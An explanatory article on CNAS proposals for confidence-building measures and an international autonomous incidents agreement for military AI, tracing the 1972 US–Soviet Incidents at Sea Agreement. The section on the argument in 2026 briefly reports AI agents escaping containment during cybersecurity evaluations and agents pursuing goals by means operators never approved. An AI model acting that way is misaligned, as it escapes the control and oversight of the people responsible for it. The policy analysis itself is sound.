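# CNAS proposals for confidence-building measures and incident agreements on military AI

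## Confidence-building measures and the risk of accidental war with autonomous systems

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take to reduce the risk of a war none of them wants, such as a notification, an inspection, a shared rule of conduct or a limit on what forces do. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War, largely because they feared that a nuclear war might begin by mistake. Since 2021, several researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have proposed similar measures for military artificial intelligence (AI) and for uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. Their best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how such machines behave when they meet another country's forces. It is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that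 the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

### The authors and their texts

CNAS takes no institutional positions, so each proposal belongs to the people who signed it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and is now executive vice president of CNAS. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who held an adjunct post at CNAS in 2021 and then served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024. Thomas Shugart is an adjunct senior fellow in the CNAS defence programme. Jacob Stokes, a former adviser in the White House and Congress, is deputy director of its Indo-Pacific programme. Their main texts are these:

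- January 2021: Horowitz and Scharre, *AI and International Stability*, a survey of thirteen possible measures, among them the incidents agreement.
- July 2023: Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*.
- February 2024: Stokes's testimony on China's military AI to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.
- March 2024: Shugart, *Autonomy and International Stability*, with draft rules for US and Chinese uncrewed ships and aircraft.
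- February 2025: Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, *Averting AI Armageddon*, on AI and nuclear weapons.
- November 2025: Stokes and Scharre, *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards*, an article in the trade publication Breaking Defense.
- May 2026: Stokes and Daniel Remler, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*.

### What counts as a confidence-building measure

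Horowitz and Scharre define CBMs as actions by one or more states to "build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict". They use four categories from Marie-France Desjardins's 1996 study *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*. Information-sharing and communication includes hotlines and advance notice of exercises. Inspections and observers let one side watch the other, as when European states began inviting foreign officers to their manoeuvres in the 1970s. "Rules of the road" govern how forces behave when they meet. The 1972 agreement set such rules for American and Soviet warships. Limits on readiness and operations restrict what forces may do, or where.

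The restraints India and China agreed to along their disputed Himalayan border are an example of such limits. When their troops clashed there in 2020, Shugart notes, they fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, but men still died. Much like Horowitz and Scharre, Shugart thinks the agreements failed to prevent the fighting but probably reduced the number of deaths. Cooperation on the border has deteriorated further since.

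Desjardins warns in her study that CBMs had been oversold, since they take the same painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between rivals and can fail in the same ways. Shugart comes close to agreeing. He concludes from the history of CBMs that successful ones are rare, and that negotiating one can use up trust as well as build it.

In arms control, parties agree to forgo or limit developing, fielding or using a weapon, while a CBM usually leaves the weapon alone and deals with information and conduct around it. The two can overlap. One of the measures that Horowitz and Scharre discuss is a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, which closely resembles arms control by their own definition. They prefer to work on CBMs partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, and they think expecting militaries to give it up is as unreasonable as expecting them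 to give up computers or electricity. Shugart goes further and regards large-scale deployment of lethal autonomous weapons at sea and in the air as probably inevitable. Anyone who thinks a ban is still achievable will find the case for settling for CBMs weaker.

### From the hotline to Helsinki

Governments had discussed safeguards against surprise attack since the Soviet Union proposed some in 1954, but a 1958 conference of experts on the subject in Geneva produced no conclusive results. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the matter urgent. That December, American diplomats proposed direct links between capitals, and on 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline.

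The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, with no telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Washington transmitted in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government agreed to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to give up weapons or restrict the movement of its forces. According to the official American history attached to the memorandum that set up the hotline, the United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean, and it was used again during the 1973 war.

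The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, and in 1975 confidence-building measures gained formal standing in the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states adopted at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. According to a history of the measures by the OSCE, the conference's successor, states feared that a large exercise on land could conceal preparations for an attack. They therefore agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops in advance and to invite observers voluntarily. An American government briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes the two measures as "modest but significant" and credits the smaller European countries with pressing for them.

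A fleet movement or troop exercise can look like the start of a war, and these measures gave the other side a way to find out that it was not. They all rested on the assumption that a person was in charge of the ship or division and could explain what it was doing.

### Autonomy and two kinds of unintended escalation

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. If it is remotely piloted, a person steers it over a communications link. An autonomous system carries out some or all of its task without a human directing each action. It can follow rules written in advance and does not need machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. The Aegis air-defence system has operated semi-autonomously on American warships for decades. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it. It can select targets from their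 electronic emissions.

An observer may be unable to tell whether an approaching craft is autonomous or remotely piloted. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, as Shugart points out, and the hull or airframe can be the same. One craft may also have several modes, with a remote pilot in control until someone jams the link and software in control afterward. Shugart expects a growing share of uncrewed systems to become autonomous, partly because the United States and China would each try to cut the other's communications in a war.

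Unintended escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Escalation is accidental when a conflict grows because of an event that nobody planned. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake; the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Escalation is inadvertent when someone acts deliberately but misjudges the effect. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and their commanders did not expect this to bring China into the war. A software fault that sends a drone across a border would be an accident. Stationing armed drones near a disputed island, in the belief that the neighbour would not mind, could lead to inadvertent escalation.

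Sound engineering and procedures make accidents rarer. To avoid inadvertent escalation, a government has to learn what the other side regards as a provocation, which usually means talking to it. Threats of retaliation do little in either case, because nobody has chosen to escalate.

### How a machine could start a conflict nobody ordered

Horowitz and Scharre describe several ways an autonomous system could lead to an unwanted conflict. The most familiar is brittleness. A machine-learning system can perform very well in the laboratory but fail badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. Their civilian example is the self-driving car, which may be safer than a human driver in some settings but fail fatally in others that a person would handle easily. Militaries face the added difficulty that the events they most need a system to handle are rare. There is no large set of real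 nuclear attacks for training a warning system, and data on how an opponent behaves across a whole battlefield are also scarce. Testing can expose some faults, but militaries competing with rivals may be tempted to cut it short.

A system can also do harm while working as its designers intended. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a national leadership whose guidance is "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can interpret that guidance and depart from more specific orders when circumstances change. Whoever deploys an autonomous vessel has to turn the guidance into instructions beforehand, without being able to foresee every encounter, and the vessel will follow them even when they no longer fit. Leaders who send such systems into a crisis in effect limit their own ability to change course. The counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who used his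 own judgment in 1983 and decided that a computer warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Harm caused by following instructions literally has features of both types of escalation, because the system has not malfunctioned but no commander wanted the act.

Two systems that each work well alone may also cause trouble when they interact. A military can test its own drone, but it can hardly rehearse every encounter with a rival's drone whose code it has never seen. Horowitz and Scharre give two commercial examples of simple algorithms producing strange results together: the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and a book about flies whose price on Amazon reached $23,698,655.93 in 2011. The analogy is limited because, as they accept, humans would in most cases still decide how to respond to a military incident. They are partly concerned with lesser acts, such as a craft entering another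 state's territory, that raise suspicion or inflame public opinion without leading directly to war. A more distant possibility is fighting so fast that small mistakes multiply before people can intervene. Some American writers call this "hyperwar", and some Chinese writers call it a battlefield "singularity".

Militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can continue its mission when it loses contact with its operators. But nobody can recall the craft until contact is restored. If political leaders agree on a ceasefire in the meantime, the craft may go on fighting, and the other side may conclude that the offer was not sincere.

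The difficulty most relevant to incident agreements is judging intent. If an autonomous vessel fires on a foreign patrol boat, the patrol boat's government has to decide whether the rival's leaders were sending a deliberate signal or the vessel malfunctioned. Even if the vessel worked perfectly, outsiders cannot be sure that any human intended what it did, and they may find an apology hard to believe.

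Horowitz and Scharre concede that human forces present similar problems. Leaders have never had perfect control over deployed troops, and their opponents have often had to guess whether a local commander was acting on orders. The Battle of New Orleans took place in January 1815, after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly. Horowitz and Scharre therefore claim only that autonomous systems would make these problems worse, mainly because people are better than software at reading a situation and adapting their instructions to it. That seems plausible, but they infer it from the properties of software and do not estimate how much more often incidents would occur.

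An incident also need not lead to war. An article on CNAS's own site (CNAS, 2024) objects that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Shugart grants that few major wars have begun with an accident, but argues that the United States and China are unusually exposed. They would probably disagree about whose waters an incident happened in, and when he wrote, they were not using military communication links like those Washington and Moscow had maintained. Most important in his view, both have forces that do far better if they strike first, so a government that believed an attack was coming would have little time to check. His argument therefore depends less on machines failing often than on how hard it might be to keep a single failure from escalating.

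### The argument in 2026

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. That is now out of date, because AI agents built on large language models take loosely worded goals and work out the steps themselves. A drone ship does not have to use such a model, however, and simpler software still has the same faults. Where militaries do use agents, the worry is more that a system will pursue its goal by means its operators never approved. Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents* recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has warned in another CNAS text that telling an agentic system what to accomplish is much easier than specifying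 the task in full.

General-purpose models may also add to the danger as advisers. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the Beijing summit of May 2026, reports that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, show escalatory tendencies in national security scenarios. An official who relied on such a model could escalate even if no drone had malfunctioned.

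Horowitz has also revised the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear forces, he still expects most algorithms to perform badly outside the context of their programming. He gives more weight to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement, and cites the American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. If operators defer to the system, keeping a human in charge offers less protection than it appears to. But he also gives reasons to think the dangers are exaggerated. Many of the alarming scenarios require leaders to give up control over escalation, which they generally hate to do. This weakens the 2021 picture of governments restricting their own options, at least for nuclear weapons. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center reaches a similar conclusion about conventional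 forces. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, it argues, the risk of escalation would probably lead American policymakers to confine autonomous weapon systems to tasks such as collecting intelligence or deploying smart mines.

Horowitz considers the evidence too thin to settle which view is right. He still proposes an autonomous incidents agreement again, though he judges that the original 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly".

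## The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1940s and 1950s, American and Soviet forces clashed mostly in the air. American surveillance flights sometimes entered Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces attacked them. According to *Cold War at sea*, naval historian David Winkler's doctoral dissertation, the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes and aired their grievances at the United Nations, with mixed results. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and the incidents spread to the sea. Winkler attributes the incidents of that decade to this build-up. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov directed the build-up after the Cuban missile crisis.

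The US and Soviet navies wanted to watch each other at close range, and each accused the other of harassment. Ships bumped, aircraft passed very near one another, and crews made threatening movements. A carrier has to hold a steady course while it launches planes, so a ship could disrupt the launch by steering across its bow. On 10 and 11 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two different Soviet destroyers in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*. The ordinary collision rules do not fully account for one ship shadowing another, so they gave captains limited help. No recognised international rules covered how a military aircraft should approach a foreign ship or aircraft.

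### Negotiation and signing

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, dates the proposal to April, while the Federation of American Scientists dates it to March. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs treated the subject as a practical one and kept it away from political attention. At American insistence, the agreement has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines.

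John Warner, the Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report describes it as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the treaty record does not support this. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* lists it as a separate agreement, number 7379 in the department's treaty series, in force from the day of signature. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which did come out of SALT I, was concluded at the same summit, but its published text, *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR*, is dated 26 May, and it took effect only in October. Unlike SALT I, which limited weapons, the naval agreement did not restrict the size or armament of either fleet.

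### What the ten articles require

Most of the articles concern what a captain or pilot may do near the other side's forces.

- **Article I** defines "ship", "aircraft" and "formation".
- **Article II** obliges each government to instruct its captains to observe the letter and spirit of the international collision rules.
- **Article III** contains the rules for ships. They must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision", in the wording that Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, quotes. They may not hinder the other side's formations, and a ship that is shadowing another must keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it. Captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launch objects towards passing ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. They must use recognised signals to show what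 they intend, and warn of submarines exercising nearby.
- **Article IV** requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution and prudence when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. It forbids simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and the dropping of hazardous objects near them.
- **Article V** deals with signals before a ship launches or lands aircraft, and with navigation lights at night.
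- **Article VI** requires notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- **Article VII** makes the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow the channel for information about incidents.
- **Article VIII** sets a term of three years, with automatic renewal unless one side withdraws.
- **Article IX** provides for a yearly meeting to review how the agreement is working.
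- **Article X** creates a committee to study, among other things, whether ships and aircraft should keep fixed distances from one another.

The parties never adopted fixed distances, so captains and pilots still had to judge what distance was safe. The first annual review, in May 1973, produced a protocol that extended some of the protection to non-military ships. Each side agreed not to make simulated attacks on the other's merchant and fishing vessels, and to tell the owners and crews of its own vessels about the agreement's safety provisions.

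In 1974 the two navies added a code of supplementary signals. A crew sends a short prefix by flag, flashing light or radio to show that the next signal group comes from this code rather than the ordinary international one. The 2008 instruction also allows plain spoken English when safety requires it. Its list of forbidden acts is longer than the original list and includes intentionally interfering with communications and using lasers in ways that injure people or damage equipment.

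Soon after an incident, the U.S. Navy may raise it with the Russian naval attaché based on a brief message from the ship. Under the instruction, officers are not to call these exchanges diplomatic protests, which go through diplomats. A detailed report follows within fifteen working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction of the ships' tracks and, if possible, narrated video. Commanders report alleged American violations as well as Russian ones, and both kinds of report go into the annual review.

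### Whether the text covers craft without a crew

Article I defines a warship in terms borrowed from the law of the sea. It must be under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline". The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has almost the same requirement, as IADC Lexicon's *Warships* shows. Article I defines "aircraft" as "all military manned heavier-than-air and lighter-than-air craft, excluding space craft". On the plain wording, these definitions exclude uncrewed fighting ships and drone aircraft.

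Two readings might still bring uncrewed craft under the agreement. The definition of "ship" also includes naval auxiliaries, such as supply vessels, without mentioning a crew, so a government could argue that it covers an uncrewed support vessel. A drone could also count as an object launched towards a ship, which the agreement forbids if it creates a hazard. This reading would restrain the drone's operator but would not protect the drone. The American drone that collided with a Russian aircraft over the Black Sea in 2023, for example, was not an aircraft under the 1972 definition.

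The negotiators were dealing with an existing problem that *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) calls "close tracking", in which piloted ships or aircraft change speed or direction, or overtake, at close quarters.

### The 1973 Middle East war

The agreement faced its first serious test in October 1973, seventeen months after it was signed. While Israel fought Egypt and Syria, the American Sixth Fleet and the Soviet Mediterranean squadron manoeuvred around each other for weeks. The most detailed account is Bouchard's Stanford dissertation, *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (1988). By 31 October the Soviet Union had 95 naval vessels in the Mediterranean, 23 of them submarines, against about 60 American ships. Bouchard estimates that the Soviet force could fire some 80 anti-ship missiles in its first salvo, up from about 20 at the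 start of the war.

From 26 October to 3 November the Soviet ships practised attacks using the American carriers as simulated targets. For the first few days White House orders kept the carriers in small, fixed operating areas, where they were easy to find. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* judged the balance so close that whichever side struck first would probably have won.

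Yet Bouchard found no collisions or other dangerous incidents between the two navies, and Soviet ships did not harass the Sixth Fleet at close quarters as they had during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012), however, describes the Soviet shadowing as aggressive, and Goldstein and Zhukov, in *A Tale of Two Fleets*, conclude from Russian sources that the standoff was more dangerous than most people have appreciated. These accounts can be reconciled, because their missiles and proximity made the fleets an extreme threat to each other even though individual captains handled their ships with care.

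Bouchard also considers how the Americans could have told the Soviet exercise from a real attack. They were watching for the last steps before a launch, such as opening missile tube doors or locking on with fire-control radar. The absence of those steps may have been their only evidence that it was a drill. This suggests that the ban on aiming weapons has a practical use, because preparations to fire are easier to notice when crews do not ordinarily point weapons at each other. However, Bouchard does not draw that conclusion, and nothing in his account shows that the Soviet crews held back because of the agreement.

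### The reviews of the 1980s

Relations were much worse by 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days, and reported two more incidents later in the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it. He said that a postponement might let Moscow claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for such violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that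 their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, explained in 1983 how the reviews changed behaviour. When a particular kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become far less common than before the agreement.

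Lehman gave no figures with that remark, and good ones are hard to find. Winkler's 2017 book lists about 250 adversarial encounters, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018), but that is not a yearly rate. A useful comparison would define an incident the same way before and after 1972, and adjust for how often the fleets met and for a change in reporting. Officers had more reason to record complaints once they had a forum for presenting them, which would make the decline look smaller than it was.

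### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The American ships had entered to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships pass through a country's coastal waters without its permission.

In his CNAS report, Shugart cites Soviet "shouldering" of American ships in the 1980s as a case of a country breaking a confidence-building measure that had become inconvenient. The best-known example, the Black Sea collisions, fits that description poorly because the agreement governs conduct on and over the high seas, and these ships were in coastal waters. The two governments also disagreed about the law, and a rule about keeping clear could not settle that dispute. Shugart's broader point that such measures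 do not stop deliberate acts still holds, since the Soviet captains meant to hit the American ships.

Later agreements addressed both problems. The Naval War College's *Annotated Supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (1997) includes a joint American and Soviet statement on the territorial sea. In June 1989 the two militaries signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers encounters on land and in territorial waters. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the idea for this agreement in 1987, before the collisions, and its drafters modeled it on the 1972 agreement.

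### Explanations for its success

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined the agreement in "A Quiet Success for Arms Control", a 1985 article in *International Security*. He and later historians point to several features that helped the agreement last.

The two navies were comparable. By the early 1970s both operated around the world, and both shadowed other ships and could be shadowed themselves, so each had something to gain from restraint. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which summarises a case against copying the pact for China, stresses that the Soviet fleet was truly global. But equality cannot have been a condition for signing, since the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve allies with such agreements, including Norway, Portugal and Greece, whose navies were far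 smaller. The British version repeats the central rule on keeping well clear (FCDO, 1987). Smaller navies evidently saw some value in the rules, although their signatures do not show that the rules worked as well for them.

Both sides were also vulnerable. A collision could sink an expensive ship and kill its crew, and a captain who mistook harassment for an attack might start a fight that neither government wanted. A false alarm would have been especially dangerous in the Mediterranean in 1973, because firing first carried such an advantage there.

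Naval officers ran the agreement and could discuss a manoeuvre as a matter of seamanship. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, describes the rapport between the first heads of delegation, Vice Admiral Weinel and Admiral Alekseyev. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing when the delegation came to Washington for the first review. When Weinel landed in Moscow a year later, the Soviet reception committee timed the baggage handlers, who delivered the bags in a little over four minutes. In *Cold War at sea*, Winkler concludes that these navy-to-navy channels changed the behaviour of the two fleets more successfully than ordinary diplomacy had. As relations worsened in the 1980s, the reviews became the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers used them to raise other concerns.

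Low publicity made concessions easier, because an admiral could admit a fault without embarrassing the government. The secrecy was not complete, as Lehman's news conference shows. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or require either navy to stop its surveillance. Compliance was easy to check because the other side's crew was usually close enough to see what happened.

### Whether the agreement caused the decline

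The agreement took effect during détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, and a friendlier political climate might have reduced harassment anyway. The two governments may also have signed because they had already decided to behave better. In either case, the agreement would deserve less credit than Lehman gave it.

The 1973 war is the best evidence against the détente explanation. Tension was acute and the Soviet squadron was much stronger than in 1967, yet its ships harassed the Sixth Fleet less. However, Soviet commanders could by then threaten the carriers with missiles, and may no longer have needed to threaten them with collision. The reviews of the 1980s are harder to discount. Détente was over, but Winkler still found that conduct remained correct and professional with small exceptions, and Lehman described specific practices that stopped after complaints. Lehman was an official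 praising his own service's channel, but he also acknowledged that the Americans had changed their own procedures, and it is difficult to see how a general improvement in relations could have produced those changes in 1983.

The agreement therefore probably reduced dangerous conduct, though nobody has measured well by how much. Its effect on the risk of war is much less certain. Horowitz's verdict of a mild effect is easier to defend than the claim, in a *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs* review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, that the agreement helped considerably to keep the Cold War cold. The many incidents of the 1960s, before the agreement, had not led to war either.

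### Which conditions need human crews

Attachés and review delegations work ashore, so they could discuss an incident between two drones as readily as one between two destroyers. The agreement's low publicity, its lack of force limits, and the comparability of the two sides do not depend on crews either. Two countries with similar drone fleets would be about equally exposed to each other's harassment. Evidence might improve, because an uncrewed ship can record its position and sensor data continuously, although its owner may not want to show a rival what the sensors can detect.

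Vulnerability depends much more on who is aboard. A captain who steered too close to another ship in 1967 was endangering himself and his crew. According to a paper from JIIA, a Japanese research institute, the agreement relied on the self-control of ship commanders, and the fear of dying must have strengthened it. An uncrewed vessel can maneuver recklessly without endangering anyone aboard. Losing one is also less likely to enrage the public at home, so uncrewed vessels could make escalation either more or less likely. The worst case may be an encounter between an uncrewed craft and a crewed ship, where only one side has lives at stake.

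The rules on manoeuvring depend heavily on judgement. An experienced officer understands "well clear" and "greatest caution and prudence", and a remote pilot can apply them while the communications link holds. For an autonomous craft, engineers would have to turn them into distances and speeds in advance or rely on the software to interpret them. The 1972 parties could not agree on fixed distances even for crewed ships. Some of the other rules would become more or less important. Shining a searchlight at a bridge has little effect if nobody is there, but jamming a remotely piloted craft can cut it off from its pilot.

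Correcting bad behaviour would also work differently. After a complaint at an annual review, an admiral could order captains to stop a practice. With an autonomous fleet, the navy would instead change the software or the mission instructions, and that change might spread faster and more evenly than a new habit among officers. The other navy could check whether the change had worked without inspecting the code, by watching what the vessels did before the next meeting, much as the Americans and Soviets watched each other.

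## The 2021 proposal for an international autonomous incidents agreement

In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement that would cover autonomous craft, especially in the air and at sea. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines ships and aircraft in terms that exclude most uncrewed craft. Agreeing on rules in advance would make encounters more predictable and give governments some basis for judging whether a human had intended what a machine did. If a craft broke a rule that its owner had publicly accepted, a malfunction would be a somewhat more believable explanation.

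### How firmly they proposed it

Horowitz and Scharre outline the agreement in about ten paragraphs but do not draft its text. The outline is part of a long survey that also covers the testing of military AI and its use with nuclear weapons. They present all their measures as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and say they are not advocating any particular one. The survey drew on workshops held in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford universities, and online in 2019 and 2020. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the project.

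Horowitz had already made the general case for confidence-building measures in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an *Orbis* article written with Kahn and Mahoney. The article argued that militaries that have never used a new technology in war cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and that talks between governments could help them learn sooner. It also warned that measures taken from the Cold War would probably fail unless governments adapted them to present conditions. An incidents agreement is one such measure, so its success would probably depend on how governments adapted it.

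Horowitz was less reserved outside the survey. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also from January 2021, he and Lauren Kahn wrote that the Biden administration had an opportunity to foster international cooperation on military AI. That March, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz named an agreement like the Incidents at Sea Agreement as one way to "buy down risk".

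Horowitz shifted the emphasis when he returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* in 2026. He describes the agreement there mainly as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and says little about rules of manoeuvre. Restricting it to machine learning could leave out craft that follow hand-written instructions, even though such craft can be just as hard for an outsider to interpret. However, Horowitz expects AI to become part of nearly all systems, so the restriction may not matter for long.

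### What the agreement could contain

The 2021 version centers on a set of rules for encounters. Horowitz and Scharre leave the content of the rules open, but it could be modeled on the 1972 articles and include, for example, a minimum distance from warships or a ban on simulated attacks. The agreement need not be legally binding and could be less formal than the 1972 one, but they think the parties would probably have to write it down so that each knows what to expect of the other. They also acknowledge that written rules may not be enough. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, and incidents between their forces continued. Horowitz and Scharre still see those agreements as a possible foundation, and they are somewhat encouraged that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, called for similar measures in 2020.

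States could also give notice when they plan to send autonomous systems into a disputed area. The 2021 survey lists no particular drawback to this, but Horowitz wrote in 2026 that any exchange of information could reveal a military's capabilities, or help a rival make its own systems more reliable and therefore more effective. Giving notice is also diplomatically awkward, because a government that announces each patrol in waters its neighbour claims may appear to be asking permission. The United States has long rejected demands for advance notice of its warships' passage. The wording would have to avoid conceding any claim to the disputed waters.

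The proposal also provides for consultation between the two militaries, and possibly a hotline for officers to use during an incident. If one side sends an autonomous vessel into contested waters, the other could ask how it will behave. The owner could answer in private, with less pressure to look strong to a domestic audience. Horowitz and Scharre caution that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is lowest, which is when both sides need them most. A telephone call is also too slow to interrupt an exchange of fire between machines. It would be more useful in the hours afterwards, while the two governments decide whether to treat the exchange as an attack.

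The survey lists two further measures separately, although both concern the same encounters and could go into the same agreement. One is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show others how autonomous they are. Militaries already use similar signals. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, and the opponent can believe the signal because the missiles are visible. An opponent cannot verify a mark of autonomy by looking at it, since the owner can paint anything on the hull. Horowitz and Scharre therefore say that marks would work only if owners had strong reasons to tell the truth and little to gain from lying.

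An owner might falsely mark a remotely piloted craft as autonomous to blame the software for a deliberate provocation, or present an autonomous craft as piloted in the hope that rivals will harass it less if they think somebody is watching. Honest marking also has a military disadvantage, because an opponent can use the mark to judge whether jamming the communications link is likely to disable the craft.

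A signal showing a craft's level of autonomy could mislead even if it were honest. "Levels of autonomy" are hard to define, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out to Horowitz and Scharre, and many craft switch between modes. People have misunderstood automated systems they were operating themselves. The survey cites the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and a foreign officer looking at a drone from a passing ship would know far less than those pilots did. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal, or more so. They mention an alternative, in which everyone understands that a given type of craft behaves in a given way, just as some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others cannot. Observers would then not need to interpret a code of lights,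 but a software change could make their understanding wrong without changing how the craft looks.

The other measure is to close certain areas to autonomous systems. Candidates include demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones (waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and seabed resources). Horowitz and Scharre point out that the most dangerous areas are those where states disagree about ownership, so staying out might look like giving up a claim or freedom of navigation. They expect closures to work best where the parties already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

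A closure would also be hard to check if it applied only to autonomous craft. A coastguard that finds a foreign drone in the closed area cannot tell by looking whether software or a remote pilot is steering it, and the owner can always claim that a pilot is. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be much easier to monitor, but navies would have to give up much more, particularly if the ban covered whole economic zones.

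### Maritime prize law as a precedent

Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre draw on prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime. It began in the twelfth century, and European states developed it more fully between the fifteenth and nineteenth. Its rules covered which ships a captain could attack, how much force he could use, how ships identified themselves, and what happened to the cargo and crew. They applied to warships and to privateers, private vessels that a government licensed to seize enemy shipping. Both spent long periods out of reach of their governments, so rulers had to decide beforehand what the ships could do. Horowitz and Scharre see the same problem in an autonomous craft that operates for a time without contact with its owner.

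The comparison is useful because it concerns delegation, whereas the 1972 agreement concerns harassment. But prize law had a means of enforcement that the survey does not discuss. A captor normally had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was not, the owner could recover the ship and sometimes damages, so a privateer who wanted to sell a cargo had a financial reason to follow the rules. A drone's owner does not need a court's approval for its actions, so an incidents agreement would have to rely on other incentives.

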